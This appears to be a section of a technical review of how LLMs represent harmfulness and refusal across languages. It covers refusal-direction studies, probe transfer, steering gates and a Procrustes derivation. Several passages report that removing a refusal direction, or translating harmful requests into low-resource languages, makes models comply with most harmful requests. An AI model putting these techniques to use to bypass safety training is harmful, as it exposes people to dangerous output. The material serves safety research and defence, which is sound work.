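The English harmfulness direction controlled the larger Llama 2 models in other languages almost as well as each language's own direction did, as it had in the 7-billion-parameter version. The 13-billion-parameter model complied with 95% of harmful requests under the English direction and 98% under the language's own. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 79% and 83%.

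Newer models have very similar directions across languages for at least one simpler concept, sentiment. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares directions for positive and negative sentiment in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. The cosine between a single language's direction and a multilingual one was mostly above 0.98. Javanese had the lowest, at 0.94 in Qwen 3 and 0.97 in Llama 3.2. If the multilingual direction pools the languages it is compared with, that alone raises the cosine. Five unrelated directions of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.45 with their average. The reported values are far higher, so these models seem to represent sentiment similarly across the languages tested.

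### Nearly parallel refusal directions

Wang and colleagues made the strongest case that a safety-related direction is universal across languages. They used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages, and called the result PolyRefuse. The 14 languages include English, Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Thai, and only Yoruba is clearly low-resource. For each language, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, using the tokens that the chat template adds after the request.

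In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, directions from different languages were highly similar around the layers where the refusal signal was strongest. Wang and colleagues show the cosines only as heatmap colours, so a reader can't tell whether "approximately parallel" means 0.7 or 0.95. They also plot the activations in two dimensions, with arrows for the directions, but they describe the arrows as illustrative, so the evidence of parallelism comes from the heatmaps.

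When Wang and colleagues removed the direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai, the models complied with around 90% or more of harmful requests in all the other languages where they had been refusing. This is evidence that the directions have the same effect in each language, which cosine similarity can't establish.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, the three models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 10% in English. A direction derived from Yoruba generally had little effect on refusal in other languages, though it worked somewhat better in Gemma, which refused Yoruba requests most often. Llama's refusals of Yoruba requests typically began with the English word "I", so for that model the study may largely have measured refusal in English.

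Wang and colleagues chose their harmful requests in a way that favours parallel directions. They discarded any request that the model was more likely to answer than refuse, to ensure that the activations were related to refusal. This removes few requests in German, but in a language where the model answers most harmful requests, it leaves an unusual minority that the model handles much as it would in English. The finding therefore shows that refusals look alike across languages, which doesn't imply that all harmful requests do.

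### Separation and the silhouette score

Parallel directions do not guarantee that a model separates harmful from harmless requests equally well in every language. Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. If *a* is a point's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group, its score is

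*s* = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

The score for the whole set is the average of the scores of its points. It is near 1 for tight groups that are far apart, near 0 for overlapping groups, and negative if points tend to lie closer to another group than to their own.

In the imaginary model, the harmful requests are at (5, 1) and (5, 3) and the harmless ones at (1, 1) and (1, 3). For (5, 1), *a* is 2 and *b* is the average of 4 and 4.47, or 4.24, so the score is 0.53. By symmetry, the other points have the same score. If the harmful pair moves closer, to (3, 1) and (3, 3), the score drops to 0.17, but the concept direction is still (1, 0), and a classifier using it still ranks both harmful requests above both harmless ones. The silhouette score can therefore be low even when the directions are parallel and the ranking is perfect.

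The scores for five of the languages were:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, though its lead in Gemma is small. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation explains why the models fail to refuse translated harmful requests. They also report that the harmful requests the models answered lie between the refused requests and the harmless ones, which fits this explanation.

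The Yoruba scores fit this pattern less well, because Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, yet its silhouette score is higher for Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless one. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most of the distance between two requests comes from their topic and wording, so the score depends on much more than harmfulness.

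A replication by Anastasiia Ivanova, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, shows a closer match between separation and behaviour. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the silhouette score was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. The model generally complied with more harmful requests in languages with lower scores: 5% in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 92% in Tajik and 88% in Bashkir. But Yoruba scored 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, so silhouette scores from a single model are an unreliable way to rank languages.

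### How much of the English direction remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the work on PolyRefuse. It covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each question to suit local usage and culture. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, has a literal and a cultural version of each harmful question.

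For each language, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of harmful ones, at the final input token and layer 16. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Besides the cosine with English, they report how much of the English direction the other language retains. If **e** is the English direction and **t** the direction in the other language, the retained signal is

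(**e** · **t**) / (**e** · **e**)

where the dot stands for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Since **e** · **t** equals the cosine times both lengths, and **e** · **e** is the squared length of **e**, this simplifies to

retained signal = cosine × (length of **t** / length of **e**)

In Llama, the Swahili direction had a length of 2.46 and the English direction a length of 4.16, a ratio of 0.59. The cosine was 0.46, so Swahili retained 0.46 × 0.59, or 27%, of the English signal. Even a perfectly parallel direction of that length would have retained only 59%. Dividing **e** · **t** by the English direction's squared length also makes the models comparable, since English directions are several times longer in Qwen than in Llama. For literal Twi prompts, the raw product is 20 in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama, but the retained signals are 9% and 6%.

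For the literal translations, the cosines with English and the retained signal (in brackets) were:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 (6%) | −0.03 (−2%) | −0.15 (−7%) | 0.46 (27%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 (4%) | −0.02 (−1%) | 0.07 (2%) | −0.15 (−7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.14 (9%) | 0.03 (1%) | −0.04 (−1%) | −0.02 (−1%) |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, every combination retained less than 10% of the signal, and the cultural versions gave similar results. The directions in the African languages were 28% to 60% as long as the English ones, which lowers the retained signal. But the cosines are also low, so the shorter directions are not the main reason. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm in these languages.

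That conclusion is less secure because the safe prompts came from different sources depending on the language. The English ones came from a collection of prompts for safety research, the Twi ones from a collection of English–Twi translations, and those in the other three languages from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. So each direction includes a difference between collections as well as the difference between harmful and safe, and the former varies with the language.

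Differences between the collections can hide a shared direction. Suppose harmfulness contributes the same component, of length 1, to the English and Twi directions, and each collection adds a component of length 3 that is orthogonal to the harmfulness component and to the other collection's. Each direction then has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10, and only the harmfulness component is common to both, so the cosine is 1/10, about what Oppong and colleagues found for Twi. More data from the same collections would not help, because the difference between them is the same in every sample.

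But the choice of collections can't explain all of the differences, because the safe prompts for Hausa and Swahili both came from Aya, yet in Llama the cosine with English was −0.03 for Hausa and 0.46 for Swahili. Native speakers who read Llama's answers also judged its safety behaviour relatively good in Swahili. Llama may therefore connect Swahili to its English training better than it connects the other three languages.

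The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Averaged over models, the probability that a reply would begin with a standard refusal phrase was about 1%. It was highest for Hausa, at 3.6% for the literal prompts and just under 4% for the cultural ones, although Hausa had cosines near zero in all three models. Swahili and Twi were both at about 0.2%. These figures leave out refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language, so they are weak evidence of which languages the models handle most safely.

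The literal and cultural versions had very similar directions, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the models understand the two versions alike but fail to connect either to their safety training. However, both directions come from subtracting the same safe average, which can inflate the cosine. Suppose the safe average is (0, 0), the literal average is (10, 1) and the cultural average is (10, −1). The cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Most of the similarity comes from the shared 10, which could just reflect the difference between LoDNA and the collection that supplied the safe prompts.

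Some of the rewrites are also very slight. One Swahili example, about opening a fake bank account, differs only in using a more colloquial word for "fake". A better test of cultural rewriting would compare each version with harmless questions written in the same style, so that the two directions do not share an average.

### Why the studies disagree

Both research groups used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement, but nearly everything else about their studies differs.

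| | Wang and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 13, only Yoruba clearly low-resource | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations, without those the model was inclined to answer | Corrected translations and cultural rewrites |
| Harmless prompts | Translations of one English set | Separate collections |
| Token position | Template tokens after the request | Final input token |
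| Layer | Chosen separately for each model | Layer 16 in every model |
| Noise ceiling | None reported | None reported |

The languages probably account for part of the gap. Ivanova used Wang and colleagues' prompts and procedure, yet found a direction parallel to the English one only in Belarusian. Her directions from Bashkir and Tajik also didn't reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. The model may have no usable refusal direction in those languages, or her estimates may be mostly noise. She gives error ranges for compliance and the silhouette scores but not for the cosines, so we can't tell which from her results.

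Token position matters too, though its effect is harder to predict. The template tokens mainly reflect refusal, so in a language where the model rarely refuses, their cosine with English should be low. The last token of the request should be a fairer place to look for a shared representation of harm. If that is the final input token Oppong and colleagues used, their choice of position should have raised their cosines, so it can't explain why they are so low. Their choice of layer might, because in Llama the similarity that Wang and colleagues observed peaked at a layer earlier than 16.

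A direct comparison would need few new materials because Aziz and colleagues have already translated the PolyRefuse prompts into Swahili and Amharic. One could compute the cosine similarity between each language's direction and the English direction in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, once with the PolyRefuse prompts and once with the prompts that Oppong and colleagues used. The comparison should include every harmful prompt, whether or not the model refused it, and cover both token positions and all layers. It should also include a shuffled-label control and a noise ceiling for each language.

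If the Swahili and Amharic cosines rise close to the ceiling with the PolyRefuse prompts, the mismatched safe prompts are the most likely cause of Oppong and colleagues' result. If the cosines stay near zero at every layer while the ceiling is high, the models have different directions for these languages. A low ceiling would mean only that the test needs more sentences.

German could serve as a check on the method, because the German and English directions are nearly parallel when the harmless prompts are translations of each other. Replacing the harmless German prompts with sentences from an unrelated German collection would not change how the model represents harm. If the cosine with English still fell to 0.1, mismatched collections would be enough to produce cosines like those for Twi and Hausa.

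## Applying one language's classifier to another

A harmfulness probe trained on English may work in Swahili even if the two languages' concept directions differ. To test this, a researcher trains the probe on English activations, freezes it and uses it to score Swahili activations. The layer, token position, threshold and any rescaling of the activations must also stay frozen. If the researcher uses Swahili labels to pick the best layer, for example, the test no longer measures how well an English-only monitor would do.

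The Swahili requests should also be new, not translations of the English training requests. A good translation can have nearly the same activation as the original, so the probe may label it correctly only because it memorised the original's label.

### Ranking and the threshold

The English threshold can fail in Swahili even when the AUROC within Swahili is high. In the imaginary model, the language offset made the English filter miss every harmful Swahili request, even though it ranked all of them above the harmless ones.

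Even within one language, a classifier with a high AUROC can be a poor filter. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier from Google, on English requests. Its AUROC was 0.939, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, it caught only 30% of the harmful ones.

Moving to another language can make the ranking less accurate and the old threshold unsuitable. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent models of 26 to 57 billion parameters that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. For each model, they set a confidence threshold above which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, 90% of accepted Tamil answers were correct, so the error rate doubled. Confidence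 also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. A new threshold could restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, but the models then accepted 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

Thresholds also matter for methods that change activations. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a direction that separates Qwen3-32B's ordinary assistant behaviour from role-play. An existing safety method raises any activation that scores below a threshold on this direction. When the threshold was calibrated on English, the model's ordinary state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the method would interfere with normal behaviour in those languages.

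### A low cosine with a high AUROC

Suppose that in Twi the average harmful and average harmless activations are 10 apart, and that the direction from one to the other has a cosine of only 0.1 with the English direction. The two averages are then 10 × 0.1 = 1 apart along the English direction. Whether that gap is large depends on how much individual requests vary along that direction. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the averages are 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 standard deviations apart.

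*Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, which deals with medical tests, gives a formula for the AUROC of normally distributed scores. When both groups have the same spread and their averages are *d* spreads apart, it reduces to

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For *d* = 2.5, this is Φ(1.77), or about 0.96. The English probe would rank Twi requests almost perfectly, although its direction is 84 degrees away from the Twi one. The cosine takes no account of the spread, which can be very small in some directions.

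A random direction is worth testing for the same reason. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the Twi direction would typically be about 0.016 or −0.016. If the spread is again 0.4, the averages are 0.4 spreads apart and the AUROC is 0.61, or 0.39 if the cosine is negative.

Llorente-Saguer found a similar combination in English, in four models of roughly a billion parameters. One harmfulness direction came from the activations at the last token of the prompt, and another from the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.3), but each classified harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on the activations used to find the other.

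A classifier can therefore transfer well even with near-zero cosines like those Oppong and colleagues found for African languages. The negative cosines they found are harder to reconcile with good transfer, because a direction with a negative cosine gives the average harmful request a lower score than the average harmless one.

### Refusal and harmfulness in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test of a harmfulness direction. They used Google Translate to extend PolyRefuse to 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% were high-resource, seven with 0.1% to 1% were medium-resource, and six with less than 0.1% were low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests.

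The three models, which all date from 2024, refused the following shares of harmful requests, with harmless requests in brackets:

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% (0.9%) | 74.4% (2.5%) | 28.8% (13.5%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% (1.7%) | 92.5% (1.6%) | 70.3% (10.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% (0.6%) | 69.8% (1.1%) | 32.5% (5.9%) |
| Average | 87.9% (1.1%) | 78.9% (1.7%) | 43.9% (9.8%) |

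Results in some languages were much worse than these averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals did not usefully distinguish between the two. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. The true refusal rates for harmful requests may be somewhat lower, because GPT-4o-mini, the model that judged the answers, sometimes wrongly counted them as refusals. In a human check of 600 answers in low-resource languages, 32 of its 45 errors were of this kind.

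For each model, Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined. They chose the layer where removing this direction reduced refusal most, then used the direction to score requests in all 23 languages. Most AUROCs were above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above 0.5. AUROCs were often high even in languages where the model answered most harmful requests. A direction that represented only whether the model was about to refuse should have done badly in those languages, so this direction probably also carries information about the request.

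Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the models' activations in increasing amounts to test whether the lower scores of harmful requests in low-resource languages help explain the missing refusals. The models then refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate took a larger amount than in high-resource languages. The researchers concluded that many failures to refuse happen because the models represent the harm but do not act on it.

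### Moving the threshold and restoring refusal

If the scores have only shifted, a few labelled examples should reveal the new threshold. In the imaginary model, one harmful Swahili request scores 0 and one harmless request scores −4, so a threshold of −2 fixes the filter. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind often improved classification in real models too. With so few examples, keeping the direction from the high-resource language and moving its threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction in the target language.

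Their final classifier scores a request along ten directions, one from each high-resource language, instead of a single pooled direction. It then combines the scores using learned weights. While the model writes its answer, the method adds the pooled harmfulness direction to the activations at one layer if the classifier labels the request harmful, and removes that direction if it doesn't.

The method adds the difference between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores, both from high-resource languages. For example, if a quarter of harmful requests score above 6 and a quarter of harmless ones score below 1, it adds 5.

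Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with two existing methods. CAST adds a direction when a prompt is similar enough to a stored pattern, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt. The main measure was refusal selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones. The averages for the six low-resource languages were:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
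|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST, 32 examples per class | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, 32 examples per class | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Gate, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate, 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST did no better than the unmodified models, so they are the more useful comparison. The gate improved their selectivity by about 20 points without retraining.

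Without target-language examples, however, it lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. This may be because the gate removes the harmfulness direction when it misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, which makes refusal less likely. In Swahili, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 38.6% to 29.0%, then rose to 53.7% once the classifier had 32 examples of each kind.

Adding the direction didn't always produce a refusal. In Amharic, the gate flagged 83.6% of harmful requests to Qwen, but the model still answered most of the flagged requests (52.1% of all harmful requests). *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports a similar limit in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance with harmful requests to 1% in Belarusian, but only from about 90% to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

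The evidence that the gate leaves other abilities intact is weak. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed in the four low-resource languages tested, but it had little room to fall, because the unmodified models scored only 23% to 35% and guessing gives 25%.

Aziz and colleagues also tried the classifiers on harmful requests that native speakers had translated or written. The best Gemma classifiers averaged 93% accuracy over the two classes on one collection and 90% on the other. But the harmless requests came from PolyRefuse or were translated from its English prompts, so they were the kind of easy negatives that inflated scores in Schwarz's English experiments.

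### The same test with hard negatives

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Paras Balani and Subhrakanta Panda applied English probes to nine languages under two conditions, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy condition combined harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, with harmless Alpaca instructions, and the hard condition used XSTest. NLLB, a small open translation model, translated the prompts.

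They describe the XSTest classes inconsistently. At one point, they call the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which would leave no harmful class to detect. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, the latter written mostly by slightly editing the safe prompts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The numbers match, so the experiment probably used the correct classes and only the description is wrong.

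The AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, were:

| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
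| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the average loss between the easy and hard conditions was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Aya, the losses were 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic in Qwen was 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have been no better than chance. The Aya results are a useful replication, but both models received the same translations, so any translation errors would affect both.

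A small drop in AUROC near the top of its range can mean a large loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests. If the scores are normally distributed, Qwen's AUROC of 0.997 in English corresponds to a gap of 3.9 standard deviations, and its 0.931 in Hindi to 2.1. The separation in Hindi is therefore nearly half lost. The gap is 1.1 standard deviations in Swahili and 0.2 in Amharic.

The two conditions differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones. Balani and Panda also trained a new probe for each condition at whichever layer worked best in English. In Qwen, that was layer 13 of 28 for the easy condition and layer 23 for the hard one. Xu and colleagues found that concept directions are less similar across languages near the output, so the later layer may account for part of the loss. It is unlikely to account for all of it, since Aya lost almost as much at layer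 20 of 32.

A more serious problem is that, for the other languages, Balani and Panda trained the probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. For English, they scored only prompts that the probe had not seen. The probe could therefore owe some of its success in French to memorised prompts, and it could fail in Amharic because the model doesn't place Amharic translations close to their English originals. That would mean the model aligns the two languages poorly in general, rather than that it loses harmfulness specifically.

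Shuffling the labels would be a quick check for memorisation. If a probe trained on random English labels could predict the same labels from the French translations, memorisation would partly explain why probes transfer between languages. Aziz and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their test requests separate from their training requests.

### Translation, tokenization and nine languages

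Poor translation could produce the same pattern as poor transfer. Balani and Panda therefore compared languages whose back-translations had similar chrF scores. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUROC losses were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. In the same data, Swahili and Mandarin both scored 62, with losses of 0.204 and 0.035.

These comparisons make poor overall translation quality an unlikely explanation. But chrF can fail to detect when a translation loses the one word that makes a prompt safe, and XSTest depends on such words. Its safe prompts include homonyms, such as a can of "coke", and figures of speech, such as making someone "explode with laughter". Translating "explode with laughter" literally could turn a harmless question into a violent one.

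If a fraction *f* of safe prompts became indistinguishable from harmful ones and the probe ranked everything else perfectly, the AUROC would be 1 − *f*/2. Homonyms and figures of speech make up 50 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so if all of them became indistinguishable from harmful prompts, the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.9. That drop of 0.1 is about half of the loss in Swahili and Telugu and a quarter of the loss in Amharic. Separate results for each of XSTest's ten types of prompt would show whether the losses are concentrated in these two.

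Tokenization is another possible cause. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a tokenizer's fertility as the average number of tokens it produces per word. Balani and Panda instead divide the token count by the number of words in the English original, which makes languages easier to compare. In Qwen, fertility ranged from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu, so a ten-word English question becomes about 82 tokens in Telugu. A model that receives words in such small pieces has to combine them before it can represent the request's meaning. Balani and Panda suggest that this may weaken the harmfulness signal at the last token.

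Fertility correlated with the loss at 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya. Hindi is a clear exception. Its fertility in Qwen is slightly higher than Amharic's (5.34 against 5.16), but its loss is 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

Hindi's high fertility may come from a tokenizer rule rather than a lack of training text. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that many tokenizers split vowel signs from the letters they belong to, whatever text they were trained on. In Nepali, which shares a script with Hindi, changing this rule reduced fertility from 4.78 to 1.58.

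Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations. After controlling for chrF, Balani and Panda found a correlation of about 0.7 between resource level and AUROC loss in both models. They reported p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya without correcting for the extra variable. The correction raises these to about 0.056 and 0.049, which is borderline. When fertility is also included, neither it nor resource level is a statistically significant predictor.

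Training data seems to matter independently of tokenization, at least for another concept. In a larger sample of 31 languages, Yoo and colleagues found that the assistant direction was closer to the English one in languages with more web text, even after they controlled for fertility (the average number of tokens per word).

### What remains of "knows but does not act"

The work by Aziz and colleagues is good evidence that the models have some internal sign of harm when they receive blatant requests in low-resource languages. A request for bomb-making instructions produces different activations from a request for a recipe, and strengthening this difference often makes the model refuse. Refusing blatant requests needs only this coarse distinction, so the models' failure to act on it explains a real part of the safety gap.

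But the sign may represent dangerous topics more than harmful intent. Du and colleagues found a similar contrast in the answers of newer and larger models. Their accuracy at identifying a text's topic hardly changed across languages, but their accuracy at judging toxicity fell by 37 percentage points in Swahili. If the gate also relies mainly on topic, it will refuse many harmless questions that sound alarming. Its 12.7% refusal rate on harmless requests was measured on ordinary instructions, so it is weak evidence about that risk.

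Balani and Panda tested only probes trained on English, so their evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. Qwen may be unable to distinguish harmful from harmless Amharic requests when the wording is similar, or it may distinguish them along a direction that the English probe doesn't use. A probe trained on Amharic would help decide between these possibilities.

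The experiment needs several hundred matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in Amharic, written by native speakers, and comparable pairs in English. Translated pairs would be cheaper but might inflate the models' scores. Du and colleagues tested models on two translations of the same items, and the models scored higher on a language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 comparisons.

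A researcher would train one probe on the English pairs and another on some of the Amharic pairs, then test both on the remaining Amharic pairs. None of the test requests should appear in the training data in either language. The researcher should test the probes at every layer, on both the last token of the request and the last token of the template, and compare them with a baseline classifier given only the Amharic text. The researcher would also record which requests the model refuses.

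If both probes work well and the model still answers the harmful requests, it represents the fine distinction but doesn't act on it. If only the Amharic probe works, and clearly beats the text-only classifier, the model represents the distinction in a form that an English monitor would miss. If neither works, recalibration won't help with these requests. Asking the model to translate them into English would then show whether it understands them.

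## Fitting a rotation between two languages

An English probe can fail in Amharic even if the model represents the same distinction there, because the direction that represents it may be different. If everything the model represents in Amharic is rotated in the same way relative to English, a single rotation will align the two languages, including their harmfulness directions. The method for finding such a rotation comes from work on word embeddings, where researchers used it to translate single words.

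### From dictionaries to rotations

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word embeddings separately on English and Spanish text. When they plotted the numbers one to five in both languages and turned the plots by hand, the words formed similar shapes. They therefore looked for a matrix *W* that converts the embedding *x* of an English word into the embedding *z* of its Spanish translation, by minimising the total squared error

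Σ ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ‖²

over a seed dictionary. The dictionary contained the 5,000 most frequent English words, translated with Google Translate. To translate a new word, they multiplied its embedding by *W* and looked for the Spanish word with the highest cosine. With their largest collections of text, the expected translation came first for 53% of test words and among the first five for 75%. These figures are somewhat low because synonyms counted as errors.

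This formula doesn't require *W* to be a rotation, so *W* can stretch some directions and shrink others. Murphy and Brostow (2026) recount in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that Xing and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length one in 2015 and required the map to be orthogonal. Orthogonal maps are rotations and reflections, though researchers often call both "rotations", and they preserve all lengths and angles. Smith and colleagues showed in 2017 that this constraint improves the alignment of word embeddings.

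The next method, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues published in 2018, needs no existing dictionary. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*. A small network is trained to tell converted English embeddings from real Spanish ones, while the map is trained to make them harder to tell apart. Words that end up very close together then become a dictionary for fitting a rotation. The rotation gives a better dictionary, and the process repeats.

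Artetxe and colleagues found another starting point in the same year. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) summarises their method, which computes each word's similarity to every other word in its own language and sorts the results. Words whose sorted lists match across languages form the first dictionary. The method then alternates between fitting the maps and rebuilding the dictionary, leaving out some candidate pairs at random so that early mistakes don't become permanent.

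Methods that don't use a dictionary can align groups of related words but mix up the words within a group. In one of Patra and colleagues' examples, such a method translated "aunt" as the Russian word for "grandmother". A rotation between sentences could similarly match dangerous topics across languages but miss the difference between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. It is therefore safer to use known translations where they exist.

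### Solving for the rotation

Finding the best rotation from known pairs is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published a closed-form solution in 1966. Let *A* be a table with one row for each sentence's activation in the first language, and let *B* contain the activations of the translations in the same order. Each language's average has already been subtracted. We want the orthogonal matrix *R* that brings the rows of *AR* as close as possible to the rows of *B*. The total squared error expands to

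‖*AR* − *B*‖² = ‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖² − 2 tr(*R*ᵀ*M*), where *M* = *A*ᵀ*B*

Here ‖*A*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *A*, which a rotation doesn't change, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on *R*. It contains the sum, over all sentences, of the dot product between each rotated activation and its target, so the best rotation maximizes this sum.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation: *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The stretch factors on the diagonal of Σ are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, none of them negative. Substituting this into the trace, and writing *Q* for *U*ᵀ*RV*, gives

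tr(*R*ᵀ*M*) = σ₁*Q*₁₁ + σ₂*Q*₂₂ + …

As a product of orthogonal matrices, *Q* is itself orthogonal. Its rows have length one, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of *Q* is 1, which makes *Q* the identity matrix and gives

*R* = *UV*ᵀ

In other words, the solution keeps the two rotations inside *M* and discards the stretch between them.

Suppose the three points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have the counterparts (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Both sets average (0, 0), so they need no centring. The top-left entry of *M* multiplies the first coordinate of each point by the first coordinate of its counterpart and adds the results: 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −1. The rest of the calculation is:

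| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| *M* = *A*ᵀ*B* | rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 1) |
| *M*ᵀ*M* | rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5), with eigenvalues 9 and 1 |
| Singular values (square roots of the eigenvalues) | 3 and 1 |
| Columns of *V* (eigenvectors of *M*ᵀ*M*) | (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 |
| Columns of *U* (*M* times each column of *V*, divided by its singular value) | (−1, −1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 |
| *R* = *UV*ᵀ | rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) |

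Multiplying (*x*, *y*) by this *R* gives (−*y*, *x*), a quarter turn anticlockwise. It sends (−1, −1) to (1, −1), as required. The squared error is 4 + 4 − 2 × (3 + 1) = 0.

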